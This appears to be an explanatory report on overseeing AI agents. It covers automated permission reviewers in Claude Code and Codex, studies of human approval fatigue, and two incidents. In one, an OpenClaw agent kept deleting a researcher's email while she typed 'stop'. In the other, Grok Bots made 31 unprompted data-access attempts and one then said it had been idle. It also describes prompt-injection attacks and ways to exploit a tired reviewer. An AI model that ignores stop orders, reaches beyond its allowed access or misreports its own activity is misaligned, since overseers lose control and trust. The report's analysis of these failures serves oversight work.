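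Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the reviewer's effectiveness, because Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks even with the permission checks off, when the average success rate was 0.09%.

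The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He doubts that any reviewer could catch an instruction to run an innocent-looking program that secretly steals data. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that someone could misuse to cause harm. Under that approach, Maya's agent would not be able to open her salary correspondence.

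### When a vague instruction counts as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code). The agent might respond with a force-push, a command that can overwrite the code's earlier history. The reviewing model detects the force-push but treats the user's request as permission because it seems related. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved something similar before.

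Suppose Maya's last message to her agent was "sort out the supplier while I'm away". On the fourth day, the agent drafts an email accepting the higher price. The reviewing model recognizes that the email commits the company to pay more, so it checks for Maya's consent. It finds her instruction about this supplier, which gives the agent broad freedom and makes clear that she won't be available for questions. It allows the email, though Maya may only have meant that the agent should chase a late invoice.

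A second model may add little protection here, because both models have the same vague sentence and may both read it generously, whereas a colleague in purchasing would know about the invoice.

The problem grows when agents delegate to each other. Maya's agent might ask a second agent to telephone the supplier and accept the offer. That request looks to the second agent like an instruction from its user, and so like full authorization. Anthropic's software reviews the task at the handoff, when the reviewing model can still compare it with what the human asked for.

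In March, Anthropic said that it had tried to fix the problem by rewording the model's instructions, but that every fix did more harm than good. Its current written rules are strict. To clear a block, the user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch (the line of work) that the command would overwrite. One approval normally covers one action, and nothing the user says in the conversation can clear the most serious blocks, such as those on leaking data. Anthropic's August tests do not separately measure how often the model still infers consent from too little.

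By the same standard, Maya should have written something like "you may pay this supplier up to 5% more for early delivery, once, before the 14th". She could only write that if she foresaw the offer, and in that case a fixed rule on price would be more reliable than a model's reading of her sentence.

Her prohibitions are also less secure than she might expect. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewing model blocks matching actions until the user lifts the ban. But the model finds the ban by rereading the conversation, so the ban is lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation to make room for new material. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which the software enforces in every mode. For an agent handling two weeks of email, "don't agree to any prices" belongs in a deny rule or behind an approval gate.

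### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a trial for its Team plan. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) records its release to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic says it used its test findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published data cover only Claude Code.

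In August, Enterprise customers had to opt in to auto mode, but this is no longer true of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when a developer works in the terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval, and any administrator can turn auto mode off. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default. A company on the Enterprise plan should check its settings for each product.

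OpenAI released a comparable feature, Auto-review, in April. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without network access. When it tries to act outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. In four of the seven cases Codex found a safer alternative, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user.

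In a separate test, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases of overreach that OpenAI had written for it. This doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, which missed 17%, because Anthropic collected its 52 cases from real work. OpenAI's researchers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they warn that it doesn't guarantee security. The reviewer never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent that hid its purpose could still make a request that looked harmless.

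### From code to correspondence

Neither company's figures cover an agent that writes to people, and some of the reasons for trusting these systems with code do not apply to email. Auto mode lets an agent edit project files without review because the developer can inspect and undo the edits. Auto-review rarely interrupts people, partly because about 93% of the actions in OpenAI's example never left the sandbox. An email agent can read and draft in private, but every message it sends leaves the sandbox and cannot be undone once the recipient has read it.

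The limits on the reviewing model's input also matter more for correspondence. An agent's attempt to send passwords to an unknown website is plainly wrong whatever the agent had been reading, but the meaning of "Thursday works for us" depends on the email it answers. Claude Code's reviewing model would not receive that email, because Anthropic removes such material from its input. A reviewer for correspondence would need the supplier's email, which would also expose it to any instructions hidden there.

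Anthropic's current rules partly cover confidentiality by blocking sensitive details in an outgoing message unless the user has authorized those details for that recipient. Such a rule might well have blocked the Slack post of Shane Mac's bank balances. It is harder to apply to "Maya is back on the 14th, after her operation", which could pass for ordinary politeness. Tone is harder still to judge, since a brisk reply may suit one supplier but offend another who has just done Maya a favour.

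Some of auto mode's keenest users do not rely on it for messages to other people. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health technology company Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but told Vorwerck that he had barred it from approving emails and Slack messages, because he dislikes having Claude act for him in dealings with other people. The Nuro engineer who leaves agents running overnight reviews each response himself when Claude comments on a colleague's code.

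Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a company's customers depend on. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent that works in a web browser, suggests that users stay close or return to manual approval for tasks involving "money, messages sent as you, important files". Auto mode is nevertheless the default in the newer version of that product's side panel.

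Claude can also send Gmail messages without showing them to the user first, as 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reports. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* recommends having Claude ask for approval every time.

Suppose ten of the 300 supplier emails that Maya's agent writes during her leave go beyond what she wanted. If the automated reviewer missed 17% of them, as it did with code, one or two would go out without anyone reading them. Nobody has published the equivalent rate for email, so the true number could be much higher or lower. A missed email might be a clumsy thank-you, or it might accept the supplier's price.

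Maya's company can use an automated reviewer without giving it that decision. In Claude Code, an organisation can require human approval for a particular connection, such as its mail system, and those requests then go to a person instead of the reviewing model. Maya's deputy would still have to read the emails to suppliers. The automated reviewer could take over calendar changes, file searches and internal updates, where mistakes are easier to fix.

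## Do people notice a harmful action when asked to approve it?

The protection an approval gate gives depends on how carefully a person reviews each request. If Maya's deputy reads the two-hundredth supplier email as carefully as the first, the protection may be worth half an hour a day. If they have started to tap "approve" by reflex, the gate mostly adds delay, and an automated reviewer could be the better check. Several studies from 2026 are relevant, although most concern programmers.

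People at an approval gate are prone to approval fatigue and automation bias. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as requests accumulate. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and so accept wrong suggestions. Fatigue develops over many requests, but automation bias can affect the first one, so a well-rested deputy who assumes the agent is right may still approve a bad email.

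### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and answered an agent's permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, even if the tester approved it.

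Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
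| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both checks and stopped any command that either one refused would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they caught only six. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes it less likely that a person and a model will each catch what the other misses.

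The 89.6% figure is based on the assumption that the person behaves the same way with or without an automated reviewer. A deputy working behind one might read requests more carefully because there are fewer of them, or less carefully because software has already checked them. The testers worked without a reviewer, so the experiment can't show which would happen.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have included more of the people who clicked through requests fastest.

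The early figure is more worrying for Maya's company. About five in six people approved a dangerous command before they had much time to get tired. Some may have trusted the agent, some may have already had a habit of clicking "yes", and some may not have understood the command. Giving the deputy fewer requests would not fix any of these problems.

### How far the result reaches

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the article that announced auto mode as the default. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, but the result is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

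The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would not have harmed them. A developer whose own files were at risk would probably take more care. But people who know they are being evaluated also tend to take more care, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

The published result also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused every request would score 100% on such a test but would also block all legitimate work. Auto mode rarely blocked harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier tests on real work, but the company gives no figure for how many routine requests the testers refused.

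Finally, the testers judged commands rather than messages, so the rate for email could be higher or lower than 13.6%. A bad email should be easier to catch in one respect, because a colleague in purchasing can understand "we accept the new price" without technical training. But the harm in an email may depend on a promise somebody made last month, whereas a command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who can read it.

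### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from customers who had agreed to let it be analysed. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

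This fits the experiment but does not show that manual approval caused the extra harm. Users chose the mode, and people who work on live databases may prefer manual approval because their work is dangerous. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag sessions for trivial reasons more often in auto mode, the auto mode group will contain more harmless sessions and its percentage will look better.

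Manual approval also does not mean that a person saw every action. In June, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from actions that no one was asked to approve.

### What approval rates can show

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve requests without reading them. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for individual requests as a sign that many do, but if 99 in 100 requests are harmless and wanted, a user who reads every request carefully would approve 99%. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests users should have refused, and the experiment made this possible by planting commands that deserved a refusal.

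The 39% rejection rate for plans is hard to interpret too. A user who rejects a plan may have spotted a dangerous step, or may want a smaller change or a different design. People who ask for a plan usually expect to discuss it, so sending it back is routine. We can't tell from the rate whether they would catch one harmful step among 20 sensible ones.

Plans can also encourage automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that applies older research on automation to agents, points to experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Maya's deputy might approve the plan "confirm this week's deliveries" and then stop checking what the agent agrees to in order to confirm them.

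### What reviewers say about themselves

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

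These volunteers were describing their own habits, and people seldom underrate their own diligence, so the true share who skim requests is probably higher. The survey is more informative about which requests people check closely. In it, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at anything unexpected. A harmful request that looks routine may therefore get less attention, such as the thirtieth supplier email of the day, which might accept a higher price.

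Salerno and colleagues also warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A deputy who hurriedly approved 40 emails has not decided that the forty-first should go out unread, but software that learns from past decisions could treat those approvals as permission to send it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on approvals may learn to write the smooth, confident summaries that tired people approve, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. They describe this feedback loop as possible but have not observed it.

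Some people avoid approval requests by letting the agent act automatically. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had mishandled files or had a flaw that could let them do so. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information for the user to judge it (six reports had both problems).

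In these reports, approval failed more often because the person had stopped receiving requests than because they had misread one. We can't tell from them how often approval fails overall, because people are much more likely to post about losing files than about refusing a deletion.

### People reviewing everyday tasks

Two smaller studies more closely resemble Maya's case. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, such as sending messages, spending money, deleting things and reading private information. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

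One group approved or refused every action. A second had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. The group with standing rules stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions (calculated from Yan's counts), and the group that judged every action stopped roughly 60%. The group with the automated reviewer did almost as well, but this is little evidence of the model's judgement, because the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the person.

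The standing rules did badly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent still had to ask them about most of the difficult actions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Yan counts these as failures of protection, though some participants may have noticed that the agent had exceeded its task and been happy with the result. An employee can accept extra actions from their own agent, but a deputy is in a weaker position to decide that Maya would have wanted them.

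*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what is in the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. With an ordinary approval prompt, they approved 55% of the harmful requests.

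People therefore refused about 60% of the overreaching actions in the first study and 45% of the harmful requests in the second, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differed, and so did the proportion of harmful actions. Half of the requests that Hossain and colleagues showed were harmful, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, whereas Anthropic planted one command in a whole session. Someone who sees a harmful request every few minutes soon learns to look for them. If ten of the 300 supplier emails from Maya's agent are bad, her deputy will see about one a day, so the higher detection rates are probably too optimistic for her office.

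### When more requests mean less safety

If reviewers become less attentive as requests accumulate, a company could make itself less safe by asking for approval more often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. If that number is 25, the reviewer would have a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the fiftieth request and a 20% chance from the sixty-fifth onward.

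Turan tested a simulated reviewer, assumed to tire, on 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a model passed on only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including some the reviewer never saw. Turan acknowledges that this result depends on the assumed fatigue, which was not measured in real people.

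The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers. Suppose Maya's deputy gets 100 requests a day, five of them bad and evenly spread, and catches 17% of the bad ones in the first 50 and 5% after that. The deputy would catch an average of 0.55 a day, or about one every two days. If software passed on only the 20 most suspicious requests, and these included four of the five bad ones, the deputy would catch 0.68 a day. If they included only three, the deputy would catch 0.51, slightly fewer than without the software. Sorting the requests helps only if the software sorts them well, and in all three cases most of the bad requests go uncaught.

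An outsider can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the software asked for approval of most routine actions, and never when it asked about only a quarter of them. A dishonest supplier could try this on Maya's deputy with a string of trivial questions before the one that raises the price.

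### Helping the person at the gate

The most common proposal is to reduce the number of requests, but it rests on little evidence: Turan's simulation and the decline among Anthropic's testers. In Yan's study, people with standing rules got about 11 requests each instead of 18, yet they approved a larger share of the overreaching actions. The groups differed in other ways too, and people who have written their own rules may assume that any request they still get is acceptable. Even so, a company shouldn't expect people to read requests carefully just because there are fewer of them.

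Making the consequences visible has better support, because Hossain and colleagues tested it by giving four groups of 20 people different versions of the approval request.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
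| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version of the invoice example, the reviewer read that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and had to decide for themselves whether that broke the user's instruction.

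Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. When the same facts were arranged around the action's consequence, harmful approvals fell further, from 32.5% to 24.2%, but this drop could be due to chance. After adjustment, the plausible range for the effect ran from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about four points more.

At these median times, checking 300 emails with the fuller request would take Maya's deputy about two and three-quarter hours over the fortnight, compared with an hour and 20 minutes with the short descriptions. The deputy would also refuse more good emails and see more of Maya's correspondence. The statement of consequences also has to be right. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software meant to work out the consequences, it detected 89.2% of the violations. A deputy who had learned to trust its statements could easily approve a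 violation it missed.

None of these studies planted a harmful step in a plan to see whether people would find it, so plan approval is untested as a safety measure. A related idea is to let the agent finish its work and have the user review all the changes at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer decisions from the user, and the agent succeeded as often as before. These results concern convenience and don't show that a person reading the final list of changes would spot a harmful one.

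For email, the equivalent would be an outbox that Maya's deputy clears twice a day. The deputy could compare messages and might notice that the agent had promised the same stock to two people. This arrangement would suit acknowledgements and weekly updates, but not an offer that ends at five o'clock. A thread also can't progress while its latest reply is waiting in the outbox.

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, enforcing breaks and splitting long supervision into shifts. These are sensible ideas borrowed from other kinds of work, but the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. If two colleagues alternate days reviewing correspondence with a supplier, each is fresher, but neither has followed the whole conversation.

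They also suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The deputy would answer "Would you pay 8% more to get this on Monday?" before seeing a draft that says yes. This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to lean toward an answer somebody else has already given. Doing this would be tedious for 30 emails a day but feasible for the two or three that commit money.

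They also propose planting known errors among the real requests to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses some could take a break or hand over to someone else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measures amount to workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews. Maya's deputy, who took on the job as a favour, might reasonably object to being monitored this way.

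Mitchell and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as people use agents more. Some people expect it to fade instead, because users learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a task they have not been following. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation", in which operators lose the skill to step in because the machine does most of the work. Maya's deputy won't lose that skill over two weeks of leave, but a purchasing team that let agents handle its suppliers for years might no longer know which prices were unusual. The proposed remedy is for people to do the work themselves from time to time.

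### A trial with messages and calls

None of these studies observed people supervising an absent colleague's real correspondence. A trial could recruit employees to deputise for a teammate for two weeks. One group would approve every outgoing message, and the other would see only those an automated reviewer flagged. The researchers could also run the reviewer over the first group's messages to find out which ones it would have flagged.

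The researchers would plant three harmful drafts among each deputy's 300 or so messages, such as one that accepts a higher price, one that mentions a colleague's illness and one addressed to the wrong customer. Software would intercept these drafts after the decision so that none went out. They should be rare, because deputies who saw one every hour would start to look for them. The trial should also count the good messages that each arrangement blocked or delayed, and measure how much time each arrangement took.

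To distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 70% by the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 93 planted messages in each group, or 31 deputies who receive three each. In practice each group would need more deputies, since a careless one is likely to miss all three.

Calls need a separate test, because nobody can approve each sentence in advance. Actors could play suppliers who push the agent for a commitment, and in some calls the agent would follow a script and agree when it shouldn't. The researchers would measure how often a listening deputy stepped in, how quickly they did so, and whether the supplier had already treated the deal as done. A second group could rely on a rule that only written confirmations count as commitments, with no deputy listening.

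The most important result would be the number of harmful actions that a person stopped and the automated reviewer would have allowed, which was six in Anthropic's experiment. A deputy who knows the supplier, the stock and Maya might stop many more of these than a paid tester could. If so, the approval gate is worth half an hour of the deputy's day. If the number stays close to zero even with a well-designed request, Maya's company would do better to forbid the riskiest messages outright and stop asking the deputy to review them.

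## Is telling the agent to stop enough?

Some harmful actions will get past both a human reviewer and an automated one, and then somebody has to stop the agent. Most people would start by telling it to stop. Some think this should be enough, and that an employee should be able to control an agent by talking to it, as they would an assistant. Others regard an instruction as only a request, and think control has to lie outside the agent, in something that works however the model interprets the instruction.

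In February 2026, an agent deleted a researcher's email while she was telling it to stop. In November of that year, a security company reported that an agent had kept trying to open an employee's accounts after the employee repeatedly declined its offers to check in.

### What talking does well

Maya can send "stop" from her phone in a few seconds, in the same chat where she gives the agent its work. She needs no training and doesn't have to know which computer runs the agent or where the administrator keeps its settings. A colleague who receives an odd message from the agent can reply to it.

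An instruction can also be precise. "Don't write to the steel supplier again until I'm back, but keep answering the warehouse" changes one part of the job, whereas shutting the agent down would leave the warehouse without answers too. The agent can ask which order the employee means, report how far it got and sometimes repair the damage. When Annica Benning's agent booked a restaurant for the wrong evening, she had the same agent cancel the table.

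The two incidents show some of the ways a typed "stop" can fail, but not how often it fails. Developers train models to follow instructions, and people rarely post about an agent that stopped when they asked.

People who want controls outside the model start from how instructions reach it. A reader comment under Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) points out that language models receive instructions and data through a single channel. Maya's instruction and a supplier's email both arrive as text, and although the model usually treats them differently, nothing guarantees that it will.

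Another Slashdot reader gave coding agents rules, such as never publishing code without approval, but found that they forgot the rules in long sessions. He moved the access tokens for his code-sharing site into a file that only the computer's administrator account can open. He also had to revoke the old tokens, because the agent had kept copies. This is one person's account, but it shows how the two views differ in practice, because he stopped asking the agent not to publish and removed its means of doing so.

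### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, used the personal assistant OpenClaw to sort her email. She first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, and it did well enough that she trusted it with her real one. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she says she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and to take no action until she said so.

The agent started deleting emails anyway. A screenshot of the chat shows the commands it ran and short notes about them. In one note, the agent announced a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't already on a list of emails to keep. At 6.00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent kept running commands. Yue ran to her Mac mini, the small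 desktop computer that hosted the agent, and stopped it there.

Yue suspects that the agent lost her instruction through compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, and the model no longer has access to anything the summary leaves out. The toy inbox was too small to trigger this. The real one held so much email that the software condensed the conversation, and her instruction to wait for approval apparently dropped out.

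This explanation fits the facts well, since the same kind of instruction had worked on the toy inbox, but it is Yue's own guess, and only the text of the summary could confirm it. Slashdot, summarising a report by TechCrunch, adds that the agent may have gone back to what it had been doing with the toy inbox. If Yue had approved deletions there, a summary that kept her approval but dropped her newer instruction to wait would have looked like permission.

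Maya's agent would be more exposed to this problem than Yue's, because it has to work through two weeks of correspondence. Suppose its software condenses the conversation once a day, and each summary has a 95% chance of keeping her rule "don't agree to any prices". A dropped rule doesn't come back, so hers would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting all 14 days. Nobody has published the true rate for an office agent, but whatever it is, her rule has to survive every summary because she won't be there to repeat it.

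### Why the messages from her phone did nothing

Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting emails, but it doesn't easily explain why the agent continued. Yue's orders to stop were among the newest messages in the conversation, and compaction mainly affects old ones.

The agent may not have received the messages while it was working. A message typed during a task reaches the model only when the software adds it to the model's input. Some software does this between tool calls. A simpler design keeps new messages in a queue until the current task is finished. With that design, "STOP OPENCLAW" would have stayed in the queue until the deletions were done.

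One of the agent's notes, "Keep looping until we clear everything old", suggests a further delay. If the command was a small program that repeated the deletion by itself, the model made no decisions between batches of emails. Even a message that reached the model promptly could then have come too late, unless the software could interrupt a running command.

The model may also have received Yue's messages and carried on regardless, which would be the most troubling explanation for anyone who hopes to control agents by talking to them. Yue's posts don't establish which explanation is right. The screenshot is compatible with all of them because it shows when she sent each message, but not when the model received it.

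Many Slashdot readers blamed Yue for trying the agent on an important inbox with no backup. A backup would have limited the loss, but it would not have made the agent stop. Yue could stop it only because she was close enough to run to the computer. If Maya's agent ran on a machine under her desk while she was away, she would have to phone a colleague and explain what to switch off.

### Thirty-one requests to a gateway

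Grok Bot, the always-on agent that posted Shane Mac's bank balances in Slack in the second incident, doesn't run on an office computer, so closing a laptop doesn't stop it. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* explains that each bot has a computer in the cloud and keeps working after its user leaves their own.

*xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) is a press release by the security company NewCore about its own research. NewCore had given its employees Grok Bot accounts and connected the accounts to its office software through a gateway, a program that logs each tool call and can hold or refuse it. The gateway sent a notification to the owner's phone and refused the call unless the owner approved it within three minutes.

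Over five days, two bots made 31 unprompted requests. They tried to reach Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack, the code-hosting service GitHub and the note-taking service Notion, sometimes while the owner's laptop was closed and asleep. The notifications alerted the first bot's owner, and the company's researchers set up a second bot to see whether it would do the same. Its owner gave it real work once, approved each required read for that call only, and then declined all the bot's offers to continue on its own. Each bot tried a calendar first, about four hours after setup. It made another attempt about an hour later and more the next morning.

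Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the gateway blocked all 31 requests. According to Playtech.ro's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, all of them were attempts to read, although the connections also allowed the bots to send email, change calendar events and post in Slack. AWS's baseline lets agents read without approval, so a company that followed it would have let the same requests through without notifying the owner.

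An agent that reads material nobody asked it to read creates separate risks. NewCore notes that the companies that supply an agent can retain whatever it reads in transcripts and logs. A bot that opens calendar invitations at night is also exposed to any prompt injection in them before anyone at the company has seen them.

### What the employee had refused

One owner declined the bot's offers of recurring check-ins four times in one afternoon. According to Cybernews, the bot replied, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins." In two bursts the next morning, 15 to 19 hours after the owner's last message, it tried every application it had ever been connected to.

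The employee turned down an offer four times. The Cybernews headline overstates this by saying the bot continued "even after being told to stop", although the article itself describes the refusals correctly. NewCore encourages the same reading by answering "yes" to the question of whether the bot kept trying "after being told not to". None of these accounts reports an order such as "never open my email unless I ask", so they can't show whether the bot would have obeyed one.

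The employee could still reasonably have expected the refusals to stop the bot from checking in on its own, since someone who says no to recurring check-ins presumably doesn't want unprompted ones either. But the employee had refused only a schedule that the bot offered to create in the chat. Grok Bot also had a background feature, in which xAI's servers started the bot from time to time without any message from the user. Refusing the schedule didn't switch off that feature, and the bot's promise covered only its offers.

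A clearer order might not have switched the bot off either. According to NewCore, neither users nor administrators had a setting to do so until 12 November. Even if the bot had agreed in the chat to stop, xAI's servers would still have started it the next morning. If the software had passed the order to the model each time, the model might have left the accounts alone. But that would have depended on the model's judgement each time, which is the weakness that supporters of outside control have in mind.

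xAI then added a control that lets a customer turn off what it calls "Proactive Messages". The background check-ins remain on by default. The control is in the administrative settings, so an employee who doesn't want them may have to ask an administrator. The name is also unhelpful. An administrator might take it to cover messages from the bot to its user and not realise that it governs whether the bot reads the user's mail unasked.

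### Why the bot said it had been idle

When the researchers' colleague asked the bot about the requests, it said it had made none and had been idle overnight. NewCore treats this as one of its main findings and says the bot's account of its own actions "could not be trusted".

The bot probably had no record of the background activity when it answered "idle". A language model doesn't remember each run. It answers questions about its past from the text the software supplies, and the background activity did not appear in the chat history. If the model received only that history, it would have found no activity after the owner's last message and naturally concluded that it was idle. NewCore seems to accept this explanation, since elsewhere in the release it asks why neither the bot nor its owner knew about the calls. xAI has not published what text the model received, so the explanation remains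 an inference.

A false answer can do harm even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive. "I made no calls" gave the owner a reason to stop looking, while "This chat shows no calls" would have been accurate and might have prompted them to look elsewhere. Similarly, if Maya's deputy tells an agent to stop, asks "Have you stopped?" and gets a yes, that answer reflects only what the conversation contains. The deputy needs a record from outside the agent to find out whether anything is still running.

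### How much weight the report can bear

NewCore sells the gateway that caught the requests, and the first remedies it recommends are largely things it sells. xAI's side also comes through NewCore, which says xAI's support team confirmed that the requests came from a built-in feature. Cybernews also attributes that confirmation to NewCore. According to the release, xAI's documentation describes a bot that checks in on its own, but its list of product changes mentions only brief background activity and not the access to data.

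The central finding is still plausible, because a company would have little reason to add an off switch for a feature that didn't exist. The gateway stopped the requests before they reached Google or Slack, which might otherwise have logged them too, so the claim that only the gateway recorded them is less impressive than it sounds. NewCore also says it saw the check-ins on "multiple further accounts" but gives no number, and the evidence it describes in detail comes from two bots at one company.

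The release calls the behaviour a "misalignment" and says that NewCore found no software vulnerability. If xAI's support team was right, the bot was doing what xAI had built it to do. The product's design conflicted with what its owner wanted, and the owner could not have discovered this from the chat.

Because the gateway treated silence as a refusal, it protected an owner who was asleep as well as one who read the notifications. But refusing the bots' requests didn't stop them from making new ones.

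### Repairing the conversation, or going around it

One Slashdot reader disputed that Yue's agent "went rogue" and called OpenClaw poorly written software that doesn't follow instructions correctly. That description is closer to the likely causes. An agent can keep going without intending to, because it has lost an instruction, hasn't received a new message, or doesn't control the process that starts it. A model that followed instructions better would not have helped Yue if her messages were waiting in a queue.

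Developers can fix much of what went wrong, which gives some support to people who want to control agents by talking to them. The fix depends on the problem.

| What went wrong | What the employee notices | How to make talking work | Control outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software dropped the instruction when it condensed the conversation | The agent breaks a rule it used to follow | Keep the rule in standing instructions that the software gives the model at every step | A rule in the software that refuses the action |
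| The software held new messages until the task ended | The agent keeps working and doesn't answer | Check for new messages between tool calls, and interrupt long commands | Ending the program on the computer that runs it |
| A separate process started the agent | The agent agrees to stop, and the activity continues | Connect the user's refusal to the setting that controls the process | Turning off the feature, or withdrawing access to the accounts |

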